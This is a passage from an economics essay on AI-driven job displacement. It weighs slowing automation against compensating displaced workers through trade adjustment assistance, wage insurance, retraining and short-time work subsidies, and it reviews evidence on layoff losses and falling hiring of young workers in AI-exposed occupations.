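|---|---|---|
| The harm shows only in use | More use | Less if AI looks worthwhile, possibly more if it looks doubtful |
| Laboratory tests can reveal the harm | No difference | Less if AI looks worthwhile, no difference if it looks doubtful |

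Using AI more can be right even when the decision can't be reversed, because a limited trial may be worth its risk. If the chance of harm in the example were 52 percent instead of 60, the best policy would be to use AI for somewhat less than half the work in the first year. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may help people learn, which could justify trials in a few sectors.

The main disagreement is about whether people can discover the harm without using AI widely, and then about whether they can undo it. An insurer considering job cuts can test the software while its adjusters keep their jobs, and cancel the contract if the test goes badly. But the test won't show how displaced adjusters fare when every insurer is cutting staff, and Gans acknowledges that laboratory tests miss such economy-wide effects.

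The harm to workers is also hard to reverse. Even if a firm advertises the job again, a laid-off worker can earn less for a decade or more. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, most of the automation would be over before a government could know the long-run losses from the first layoffs.

Gans's argument is therefore a good reason to introduce the software early, and Acemoglu and Lensman's is a good reason to dismiss workers more slowly. An insurer could do both, giving up some savings for a few years to learn what the system can do before dismissing anyone.

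### A model in which workers remain valuable

If displaced workers could easily move into other work, there would be less reason to delay automation. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the American labor market in which even extreme progress in AI over 20 years causes no widespread displacement. In the model, AI learns from data that workers produce on the job. A firm with enough data can dismiss the worker and rely on the data alone, or keep her and let AI take over only part of her job. Unemployed workers can pay to learn skills that AI doesn't have.

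If a worker's other skills are worth *h* and the data are worth *d*, the two together produce, before the cost of running AI,

(hᵖ + dᵖ)^(1/p)

The number *p* measures how well data can substitute for a worker, with 1 meaning perfect substitution. Chequer and colleagues estimate it at 0.484. At that value, if the worker's input *h* and the data input *d* are both 1, they produce about 4.2 together, while the data alone produce 1. Dismissing the worker therefore loses the firm about 3.2 in output, compared with 1 if the two were perfect substitutes.

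The model gives these long-run results for different kinds of progress by 2042:

| Change | Unemployment | Retraining rate | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 17% | No change |
| AI costs 90% less to use | 4.4% | 4% | +47% |
| AI can learn nine times as much of new workers' skills | 6.3% | 69% | +10% |
| Both of these | 5.0% | 57% | +59% |
| Data go out of date 90% more slowly | 6.2% | 34% | −2% |
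| Data and workers become perfect substitutes | 5.6% | 33% | +89% |
| Perfect substitutes, and AI can learn nine times as much | 14.8% | 62% | +93% |

Unemployment stays low mainly because workers and data are more productive together and because people retrain. In the last row, where AI can learn most skills and no longer works better alongside a person, unemployment reaches nearly 15 percent even though 62 percent retrain.

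The estimate of 0.484 comes from firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022. Chequer and colleagues linked the firms' survey answers to tax records and found that pay rose 2 to 3 percent faster for the workers most exposed to AI than for their colleagues. At firms that cut staff, the same comparison was about 6 to 7 points worse for the exposed workers. Most of the firms adopted AI before ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers caution that their survey may not capture the effects of modern chatbots. If today's AI replaces people more readily, the last row of the table becomes more relevant.

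Retraining in this model costs money but has no limit on places, so two-thirds of the unemployed could retrain at once without slowing each other down. Levy Yeyati assumes limited places, and that difference alone could account for much of the gap between his pessimism and their optimism. The model also doesn't let people give up on work, and its low long-run unemployment doesn't rule out heavy losses before then.

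It also doesn't compare an early start with a late one, so it weakens the case for delay but doesn't show that starting early is better. Chequer and colleagues do favor some help for people who lose out. The best policy in their model is a tax of 0.74 percent on firms' profits and data sales, which would pay about $120,000 to one in ten of the workers whom AI fully replaces.

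## The case for compensating workers and leaving the pace alone

The policy that Chequer and colleagues favor, a small tax on firms and a large payment to some of the workers AI replaces, would leave employers free to automate as fast as they like. Many economists favor the same approach to any change that makes a country richer but some of its people poorer. If the gains are larger than the losses, the government can tax part of the gains, pay the people who lost, and still have money left. Slowing the change would shrink the gains that fund this help.

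### Taxing the gains and paying the losers

The idea comes from debates about trade. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and compensate those who lost income, leaving the country richer and nobody worse off, as Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. John Hicks made a similar argument the same year, and economists still use their names for a test of whether a change is efficient. A change passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do. Economists could therefore recommend freer trade without asking how well the compensation worked, as Hyman (2018) points out in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*.

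If the software costs $10 million a year, the insurer saves $21.2 million a year by replacing 400 adjusters. If the adjusters all found work paying $10,000 a year less than before, a $4 million tax on the insurer would cover their whole loss for a year. Delaying the software for a year would also spare them $4 million, but it would cost the insurer $21.2 million, more than five times as much as the tax.

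The same calculation can count against automation. If none of the 400 ever worked again, compensating them fully would cost $31.2 million a year, more than the insurer saves. The insurer would keep its adjusters if it had to pay this bill, but if taxpayers paid it, the insurer would buy the software anyway and the country would be poorer. Leaving the pace to firms therefore works best when the firms that cut jobs pay for the losses they cause, though that charge would itself slow some automation.

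### A modest tax on the technology

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave a more general reason not to interfere with how firms produce things. If a government can tax each kind of work at its own rate, it can help adjusters by lowering the tax on their pay. A tax on software would then give them no further help and would raise the cost of settling claims.

No government can target compensation that precisely. An adjuster whose pay has dropped to $50,000 because of software owes the same income tax as a teacher who has always earned $50,000, so the government can't cut one's tax without cutting the other's. Generous help for everyone on a low income also gives well-paid people a reason to work less, as in the robot-tax model of Guerreiro and his coauthors.

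Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, ask what a government should do when it has only an ordinary income tax and a tax on the firms that use the new technology. They conclude that it should tax the technology a little, which raises the pay of the workers who compete with it without the government having to identify them. The best rate depends on how much the technology changes wages at different income levels, which economists can measure. Using evidence on robots and the existing US income tax, Costinot and Werning estimate the best rate at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to IndustryWeek's *Should We Tax Robots?*. For imports, their estimate is only 0.03 to 0.11 percent.

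A tax this small would hardly affect the insurer's plans. At 3.7 percent, it would add $370,000 to a $10 million software bill, less than 2 percent of what the insurer saves. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may get smaller as automation spreads and inequality rises, and that technological progress is always welcome. Lehr and Restrepo calculate a much higher rate, 7.5 to 10 percent, probably in part because they concentrate on the years when displaced workers are stuck in shrinking occupations. They also find that a temporary tax still helps when workers have a safety net.

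### Sixty years of paying people who lost jobs to trade

The United States tried Kaldor's idea with Trade Adjustment Assistance. President Kennedy presented it as part of a bargain in which unions accepted lower tariffs and the government looked after workers who lost their jobs to imports. Under the 1962 law, a worker could receive up to 75 percent of her old wage, including unemployment insurance, for a year, and for another 26 weeks if she was in training.

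For more than six years, officials rejected all 26 applications from workers and firms, because Congress had tightened the conditions and the tariff commission interpreted them even more strictly. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Then the Reagan administration took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. Unions called the program "burial insurance," Leibenluft reports. It lapsed in 2022 and now helps only workers approved before then.

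Even in calmer years, the program did not reach most of the people it was meant for. Chinese imports may have eliminated up to 2 million American jobs in the 2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year on average, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

One reason is that a government investigator had to decide whether each group of workers had lost their jobs because of imports, a move abroad or something else, such as new machinery. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others did from the same industry, so similar groups of workers could get different decisions depending on who handled their case.

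It would probably be even harder to prove that AI caused a layoff. An insurer that cuts 400 jobs may have bought software, lost customers and wanted to please its shareholders in the same year. The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending trade adjustment to workers displaced by technology. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations and also consider the details of each layoff. Checking a list is quicker than investigating a layoff, but someone in an unlisted job would still have to wait for officials to notice that software could do it.

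Leibenluft would mostly avoid the question of whether AI caused a layoff by helping all displaced workers. He adds that it would be perverse to give a well-paid person who loses a job to AI much more than a badly paid one whose employer closes. Helping everyone solves the problem of proof, but it makes the program much larger. The government would have to pay for all layoffs, including the many unrelated to the AI gains that were supposed to finance the payments.

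Compensation can also increase political support for fast change. Leibenluft cites Yotam Margalit's research on the 2004 election, which found that voters punished the governing party more for job losses due to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had rejected a greater share of the workers who applied for help. A program that rejects most applicants may therefore do little to build support for fast change.

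### Wage insurance

From 2009 the trade program let workers aged 50 or over choose between retraining with extended unemployment benefits and going straight back to work with wage insurance. The insurance paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. The total could not exceed $10,000, and nobody earning more than $50,000 in the new job qualified.

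In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used Census Bureau earnings records to follow 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms that had applied to the program. They compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. The two groups should be nearly identical except that only the older one could claim wage insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which makes people less likely to work. To remove this effect, the economists measured the same difference between the two age groups among workers whose firms' applications had failed, and subtracted it.

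In the first two years, workers eligible for the wage subsidy were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job, but this effect was gone after four years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. Nearly all of this gain came from returning to work sooner, by about three months on average. Their new wages were no lower, although the subsidy makes a badly paid job more attractive. The likely reason is that wage offers get worse the longer someone is out of work, so finding a job quickly made up for being less choosy.

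The program also seems to have paid for itself, because the extra taxes and the savings on unemployment benefits exceeded the government's spending on the subsidy, even when Hyman and colleagues left out any savings on disability benefits. They warn that this might not hold for a much larger program. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. If most displaced workers had wage insurance, employers might offer less and keep part of the subsidy.

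The details of the scheme also matter. Canada tried a more generous subsidy of 75 percent, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the effects were modest. That deadline would have excluded more than 40 percent of the eligible American workers who found a job. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and few did.

Most of the loss remained even with wage insurance. Before the layoff, these workers earned about $11,900 a quarter, or roughly $190,000 over four years. In the four years after it, those just too young to qualify earned $68,630, about 36 percent of that amount. Eligibility raised that share to about 46 percent. The losses were unusually large because many of the layoffs came soon after the Great Recession.

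The claims adjuster who moves from $78,020 to $68,020 would get nothing, because her new salary is above the $50,000 limit. Without that limit she would receive $10,000 over two years, but her loss over 20 years has a present value of about $135,900. To compensate office workers displaced by AI, Congress would have to raise both limits substantially and pay benefits for much longer than two years.

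### Retraining

Hyman estimated the value of the trade program's training by comparing otherwise similar workers whose petitions went to strict or lenient investigators. Petitions went to investigators by chance, so workers with a lenient one were more likely to get help for reasons unrelated to their skills or prospects. His data covered about 300,000 displaced workers over 20 years.

Workers who trained gave up about $10,000 in income while studying, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not trained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from spending more time employed. The yearly advantage shrank steadily and had disappeared by the tenth year. This decline happened only in states with short courses, and Hyman attributes it to skills that went out of date. Training for AI-displaced workers could lose its value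 in the same way, perhaps faster.

The government spent an average of $10,000 a year on each trainee's course and $15,000 a year on extended benefits, so two years of support cost about as much as the worker eventually gained. Hyman puts the program's annual rate of return between zero and 9.1 percent, and considers this a lower bound because some workers who were approved never took the training. An earlier evaluation that the Labor Department commissioned was much more negative, with an estimated net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. But it followed participants for only four years, and many of them finished their courses during the Great Recession. Workers who chose training may also have differed from those who did not, a problem that Hyman's method largely avoids.

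Using records from Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) tentatively conclude in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* that training and wage insurance may do about equally well in the long run. Wage insurance costs less and gets people back to work sooner, which makes it attractive for someone in her fifties who has few years left to use a new skill.

Some of the best results come from sector training programs, which work with employers in one industry, such as health care or information technology, and teach skills for jobs those employers are trying to fill. The programs screen applicants and often help graduates find jobs. The economist Lawrence Katz and three coauthors reviewed trials that randomly chose who could enter such programs, and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training. Most participants were low-wage workers, however, and their pay had more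 room to rise than an experienced adjuster's. The results also come from people whom the programs had judged likely to succeed.

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who trained under the main federal program from 2012 to 2024 with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of people from occupations that AI could affect by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. Most of the improvement came from moving into jobs that AI was less likely to affect, and a smaller part came from courses that taught people to work with AI.

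A gain of $12,000 a year doesn't show that training would cover the adjuster's loss of $10,000. The trainees had earned only about $40,000 a year, and their gain is measured against other people who had also lost or left jobs, so a trainee could gain $12,000 and still earn less than she once did. The August 2025 version by Hyman and colleagues, which covers a slightly shorter period, includes only people who had earnings in each of the three quarters after the program, so it leaves out anyone for whom training did not lead to steady work. Caseworkers also decided who could train, and they may have picked people with better prospects.

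In that version, trainees from exposed occupations who aimed for AI-intensive work gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than those who prepared for other jobs. Nearly all the gains came in the latest years, when employers were short of staff. Retraining may therefore do less for an insurer's employees who lose their jobs in a slump, when layoffs also cost workers more. But an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations of employment programs suggested that help works better when jobs are scarce, so the question is still open.

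### Paying people to keep their jobs

Many European governments also try to prevent layoffs by subsidizing shorter hours. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit* scheme, an employer with too little work cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing people, and the state replaces 60 percent of the lost take-home pay, or 67 percent for parents. The employer keeps experienced staff, and workers stay in a job that may suit them better than any other.

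This makes sense for a car plant that has lost orders for six months, but the insurer's problem is different. If it cut the hours of all 1,000 adjusters by 40 percent, the subsidy would cost roughly $18.7 million a year at a replacement rate of 60 percent, ignoring taxes, or almost $47,000 a year for each of the 400 jobs it protects. When the subsidy ended, the software would still be doing 40 percent of the work, and the 400 people would lose their jobs anyway.

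German law therefore limits the ordinary subsidy to temporary losses of work. People whose jobs have gone for good can receive a separate version for up to a year while employed by a special company that helps them find new work. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's version of the ordinary subsidy in the Great Recession and found that it saved jobs while it lasted, but that weak firms were especially likely to use it. When the slump dragged on, the subsidy held back workers who could have moved from those firms to better ones.

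A subsidy for shorter hours could still give workers time to retrain if AI takes over an office's work gradually. An adjuster who works three days a week and studies for two would avoid the long gap in employment that causes much of the harm. The subsidy would have to end on a fixed date and come with a place on a course, neither of which is normal for short-time work.

### Why the same layoff costs more in Spain than in Denmark

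If public policy can do much about these losses, they should differ between countries with different policies, and they do. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, measured them in seven European countries with the same method. They followed about 647,000 workers aged 50 or younger who had held their jobs for at least three years, in workplaces of at least 50 people, before those workplaces shrank by 30 percent or more. They paired each worker with a similar one, as Schmieder and colleagues did in Germany.

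| Country | Earnings loss after one year | Earnings loss after five years | Lower chance of working after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 points |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 points |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 points |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 points |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 points |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 points |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 points |

Five years after a layoff, someone who had earned €40,000 would be losing about €4,600 a year in Denmark and about €13,000 in Spain. The Spanish records begin in 2007, so a long slump strongly affects the Spanish figure.

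Most of the difference comes from people who never return to work. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, 15 to 25 percent of workers who lost their jobs in 2010 had not found another five years later. Permanent withdrawal from work accounts for 75 to 80 percent of the fall in employment in these three countries, and women are more likely than men to withdraw. People who found work again also lost pay in every country, largely because they moved to employers that paid everyone less. This explains about 35 percent of the wage loss in Spain and all of it in Portugal.

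Bertheau and colleagues rule out differences in the workers themselves, such as age or sex, as the main explanation. They note that Denmark and Sweden have the most generous welfare states and the southern countries the least generous, but they call any link to income after benefits speculative. An earlier version of their research found smaller losses three years after the layoff in countries that did more to get people back to work, for example through training, according to *Earnings declines following job loss in mass layoffs differ between countries* (2022), a press release from VATT, the Finnish research institute that employs one of the economists. Employment protection, union coverage and total spending on labor market policy did not reliably predict the losses.

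Seven countries are too few to prove that training causes the difference, since Denmark and Spain differ in many other ways. But the comparison shows that workers don't inevitably lose 25 or 30 percent of their earnings after a layoff. That helps the case for leaving the pace alone, because a country that gets most displaced workers back into jobs has much less lost income to make up. Even the most successful countries are far from full compensation, though, since a displaced worker in Denmark still earns 12 percent less after five years.

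### Help at other job seekers' expense

When a program helps one person find a job, she may take one that someone else would have gotten. An ordinary evaluation compares people who received help with people who did not. It would miss the other person's loss or even count it as a success, because the second group does worse when the first group gets help.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a large experiment designed to detect this. The French government paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. The agencies assigned each graduate a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week and look for suitable vacancies. An agency earned up to €2,100 per graduate, most of it only if the graduate found a lasting job and kept it.

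The economists divided France's participating areas into 235 local labor markets and used a lottery to set the share of eligible graduates offered help in each one at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. A second lottery chose the individuals. The economists could then compare graduates who were not chosen in markets with the program to graduates in markets without it. If the program only created extra jobs, these two groups should do equally well.

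After eight months, graduates who were offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same areas who were not. But those who were not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas without the program. The difference suggests that the program raised the chances of those offered help by only about 0.4 points. Most of the apparent gain came from a loss to others, and the gain faded with time.

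The evidence for this loss is not very strong. It is barely statistically significant, and Crépon and colleagues did not find that it grew with the share of graduates who received help, though one would expect it to. Other researchers found little sign of such losses in a British program for young people. But the French losses were greater where jobs were scarce and where the graduates competed mainly with each other, which fits the explanation that too many people were competing for a limited number of jobs.

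Those two conditions would probably hold if every insurer cut its claims staff at about the same time. Adjusters would compete mainly with each other for jobs, so helping some of them search harder would make it harder for the rest to find work. Wage insurance could have the same problem, because it works mainly by getting people into jobs sooner. When retraining places are limited, workers crowd each other out before they start looking for jobs. Cash payments to one worker don't take a vacancy from another, but they don't get anyone back to work either.

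### The part of the loss that no program covers

The American programs replace at most part of the lost pay, and usually for a limited time. Wage insurance stops after two years, and the gains from the trade program's training had disappeared after ten. Earnings records show that men laid off in good economic times still lose about 10 percent of their pay 10 to 20 years later. A permanent payment equal to the whole loss would close this gap, but it would also remove any financial reason to look for a better job, and officials would have to estimate for decades what each person would have earned.

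Compensation also misses the people a firm never hires, since a school leaver who would have joined the claims department in 2029 can't prove it. Leibenluft observes that adjustment programs respond to the loss of something people already had. Helping people who were never hired takes other policies.

How much compensation workers will need depends on who loses work to AI. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 34.7 million Americans work in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that 23.9 million of them are better placed than the typical worker to change jobs. If job losses fall mostly on this group, a modest program might be enough. The other 10.8 million would need much more help, and a program that treats everyone the same would spend most of its money on people who need it less.

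Members of Congress, government officials and AI companies have cited the trade program as a possible template for helping workers displaced by AI, while the Trump administration has proposed to close what remains of it. Leibenluft, writing in March 2026 for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization that studies inequality, proposes better support for every displaced worker, with extra help for those displaced by AI. Funding would not depend on repeated votes in Congress, payments would come quickly without a complicated approval process, and workers would have some freedom to choose their next step.

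Along with compensation, he would remove tax incentives for replacing people with machines and give workers more bargaining power. He argues that the government used the trade program as an excuse to avoid measures that might have prevented job losses. Anyone who would leave the pace of automation alone has to explain why a program for workers displaced by AI would turn out differently.

A compensation program would at least have to start on time. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, if it took as long as the trade program did to approve its first applicants, nearly all the jobs would already be gone.

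## Do the losses from mass layoffs carry over to AI job cuts?

If the insurer dismissed 400 adjusters in a good year for jobs, they would lose an estimated $44 million. That estimate comes from the records of established workers whose employers shrank by 30 percent or more, and many of those employers were manufacturers in trouble. The insurer is profitable, its adjusters do office work, and it would cut their jobs because software can do them. The adjusters' losses could be quite different, which would change how large a tax on automation or a compensation program should be.

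### When a profitable firm cuts office jobs

Workers who lose their jobs to AI could lose less than those in past mass layoffs, for several reasons. Pennsylvania's steelworkers lost their jobs while their whole industry was declining, so many were looking for work at the same time. Office workers are more likely to live near a range of employers. A profitable firm can also pay severance, give several months' notice and choose when to cut. A layoff in good times costs workers about half as much as one in a deep slump. If the software disappoints, the firm may want to rehire some of the workers it cut.

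Other things could make the losses larger. Software that settles claims for one insurer can do so for the others, and then an adjuster's skills lose value with every employer at once, whereas a bookkeeper whose factory closes for lack of orders can keep books for someone else. Profitable firms can also cut jobs by automating, and they tend to pay well. In Germany, the loss of a well-paying employer explained most of the lasting fall in displaced workers' wages. Finally, an insurer that keeps 600 of its 1,000 adjusters can keep the best ones, so other employers may suspect that it dismissed the weakest.

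Firms can also prosper while the job market for their staff gets worse. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), industries that mostly employ office workers, such as finance and insurance, have lost jobs since late 2022, even though their output has kept growing.

### What workers lose when technology changes their occupation

Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels used government surveys to follow more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. They identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade since 1980 and tracked people who lost jobs in them (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*).

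Over the ten years after losing their jobs, people displaced from shrinking occupations saw their inflation-adjusted earnings grow nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of people displaced from other occupations. They also took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and often ended up in more routine jobs. If they lost their jobs in a recession, the gap in time unemployed grew by another three weeks, and their extra risks of losing work again and of leaving the labor force each rose by five percentage points.

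The 10-point gap has the weakness Krolikowski described, because people who never lost a job are an unusually lucky comparison group. The 5-point gap largely avoids this problem by comparing displaced workers with each other. It suggests that losing a job in a shrinking occupation costs roughly twice as much as losing one elsewhere. This doesn't justify doubling the $44 million, because the mass-layoff records already include many people whose occupations were shrinking. The study also doesn't isolate layoffs caused by technology. A typist whose employer went bankrupt for other reasons would count as displaced by technology.

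Technology can hurt displaced workers even if their occupation isn't shrinking. Braxton and Taska's *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023) used online job advertisements to measure how much more often employers in each occupation asked for computer or software skills in 2017 than in 2007. It then compared the results with a government survey of displaced workers. Workers from the occupations that had changed most lost the most earnings, and Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

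Braxton and Taska (2022) attribute these losses to changes in the skills employers require. A displaced worker finds that new jobs in her occupation require skills she doesn't have, so she moves to a lower-paying occupation where her old skills are still useful. Their *Online Appendix* shows that among people who changed occupation, nearly 80 percent of those from the fastest-changing occupations moved to one with lower computer requirements, compared with about 30 percent of those from the slowest-changing. Technological change reduced earnings about as much for people who found work within seven weeks as for those who took longer, so their skills had probably fallen behind while they still had their old jobs. An insurer could therefore reduce the harm by training adjusters before dismissing them.

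Average pay rose in the occupations that changed most. An adjuster who keeps her job and learns the new system may gain from the same change that hurts a dismissed colleague. AI could have similar effects for some time because, as Freund and Mann point out, automation has historically changed the tasks within jobs long before eliminating them.

### What happens at firms that automate

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) studies Dutch firms, which are closer to the insurer than a failing factory is. Companies in the Netherlands report what they pay outside specialists for automation, which can range from warehouse systems to automated customer service. Bessen and colleagues counted a firm as automating when this spending, as a share of its other costs, was at least three times its average in other years. In the 2020 version of the paper, 10,422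 of 35,567 firms had such a jump between 2000 and 2016. They used the timing of the jumps to separate the effect of automation from other differences between firms.

Bessen and colleagues report in the published version that employees lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings over the next five years, or $5,400 for someone earning $60,000. The 2020 version, which put the loss at 10 percent, covers people who had been with the firm for at least three years. In that version, the loss came from time without work, and there was no sign of lasting damage to daily wages. Benefits replaced only part of the lost income, and older workers were more likely to retire early.

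These losses can't be compared directly with the much larger ones from mass layoffs, because the Dutch average covers everyone who worked at the firm when it automated, including the many who stayed, while the mass-layoff figures cover only people who left. If 10 out of every 100 employees bore the whole Dutch loss, each would lose 90 percent of a year's pay over five years. It is more encouraging that wages didn't fall, since lower hourly pay explained about 70 percent of the loss in Washington State after five years.

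*Automatic Reaction*, an early version of a paper by Bessen and colleagues, concluded that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do, and more gradually. Large multinationals may be an exception. *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms* found that automation at multinationals led 24 percent of existing staff to leave within four years, in addition to the roughly one-third who would have left anyway.

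Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers. Computers may have mostly helped people do their work, while automation replaced some workers. If AI mainly helps the adjusters, few of them will have to leave. But any who lose their jobs for other reasons may still lack the skills employers want, as the displaced workers Braxton and Taska studied did.

Losses also depend on the kind of work people do. Acemoglu et al. (2025) found that when Dutch firms bought robots, people in routine manual jobs lost earnings and work while employees in other roles gained. About half of these effects were due to differences between the workers themselves, since firms that bought robots had already hired people with higher earning potential. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, linked patents to workers' earnings and found that labor-saving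 technology lowers the earnings of white-collar and blue-collar workers alike.

### Do graduates lose more or less?

AI affects many jobs that require a degree, so it matters whether graduates cope better with a layoff. Mei and Rindels find that younger, college-educated and urban workers lose about half as much over ten years as other people displaced by technology, because they switch occupations more easily and move into more analytical work. A second study appears to find the opposite for graduates.

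The Chicago Fed's *The High and Lasting Costs of Job Displacement* (2024), by Kristin Butcher and Ariel Gelrud Shiro, finds that ten years after a layoff, graduates earned 36 percent less than graduates who had kept their jobs. For people without a degree, the gap was 18 percent. In the first year, however, graduates lost slightly less than others. Butcher and Shiro used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics to study people aged 25 to 55 who had worked full time for the same employer for at least two years and lost the job between 1989 and 2019.

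The comparison group could explain part of the conflict. Graduates' pay usually rises faster with experience, so a graduate who loses a job also misses larger raises. The following invented figures reproduce the Chicago Fed's gaps:

| | Graduate | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Pay before the layoff | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Pay ten years later of a similar worker who kept the job | $120,000 | $55,000 |
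| Pay ten years later of the displaced worker | $76,800 | $45,100 |
| Gap between the two | 36% | 18% |
| Change from the displaced worker's old pay | −4% | −10% |

The graduate has fallen further behind her peers but has lost a smaller share of her old pay. A study that compares each worker's pay with their former pay, or with the pay of one common group, could therefore find that graduates do better.

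The two studies also cover different people. The Goldman study, by Mei and Rindels, compares graduates with other workers from occupations that technology was shrinking, and a machine operator without a degree may have had very few good jobs to move to. In the Chicago Fed's sample, many people without a degree came from occupations that were still hiring, so they could look for similar work elsewhere. Its graduates also include people in their fifties, who have less time to change careers than the younger workers in the Goldman study. The Goldman estimate also adds up losses over the whole decade, while the 36 percent figure covers only the tenth year.

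Specialization may matter more than a degree. In *The Hedgehog's Curse*, Hernandez Martinez, Holter and Pinheiro (2022) found larger losses among displaced workers whose occupations draw on a narrow range of knowledge. They used data from Norway and from the same family of American surveys as Mei and Rindels. A 50-year-old graduate who has specialized in marine insurance may find it much harder to adapt than a young graduate who hasn't specialized yet.

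Braxton and Taska found that technological change reduced displaced workers' earnings by about the same percentage whether they were under or over 45, and whether or not they had at least two years of college. Total losses could still differ between these groups, because this estimate covers only the extra loss due to technology.

The 36 percent is probably too high. For all displaced workers, Butcher and Shiro find a loss of 25 percent after ten years. Krolikowski got the same figure from this survey, but a much smaller one after using a broader comparison group. That doesn't show whether graduates would still lose more than others under a fairer comparison.

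On balance, the evidence gives young graduates some reason for optimism about changing careers but reveals little about older, specialized graduates. In the past, many young graduates recovered by moving into analytical jobs. AI can do more and more analytical work, so the next group may have fewer such jobs to move into.

### Fewer hires instead of more layoffs

So far, the clearest change in jobs that AI can affect has been in hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzes records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divides them into fifths.

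Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10 percent in the other three fifths. Relative to where each group started, young people's employment was 19 percent lower in the exposed occupations than in the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, and overall employment kept growing.

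Employers were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. The share of workers leaving their jobs went down, and the drop in highly exposed occupations was no smaller than in those that AI affects least. Pay hardly changed. Employment declined where people mostly used AI to replace tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly used it to support their own work.

Several objections weaken the case that AI caused all of this:

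- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 to 9 percent. The pandemic may have harmed students' education, or AI may be particularly good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach.
- **The pandemic boom.** Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose relative to the least exposed fifth early in the pandemic and peaked around mid-2020. Since then it has fallen by about 30 percentage points on the same comparison, and about 13 of those points only undid the earlier rise.
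- **National surveys.** From 2022 to 2024, the Census Bureau's main household survey showed a gap of only 2 percent, compared with 13 percent in the payroll records. The two agree closely in professional, information and financial services, the sector that includes insurers.
- **Interest rates.** Tucker, in a Census Bureau working paper, found a 12.4 percent decline among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026).
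- **Denmark.** The same article notes that the decline there is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage the use of AI, where one would expect it to be largest.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that young people lost jobs overall. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses the government's monthly household survey through September 2026, also finds that the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by about 12 percent relative to other jobs and older workers. But the number itself hardly changed, and it fell in relative terms mostly because the other groups grew.

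I think the fall in hiring is real, because it shows up in several kinds of records and has continued long after the pandemic boom ended.

It is less certain how much of this AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence from California's unemployment insurance claims that graduates in occupations exposed to AI are being laid off more often.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The estimate was made in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers.

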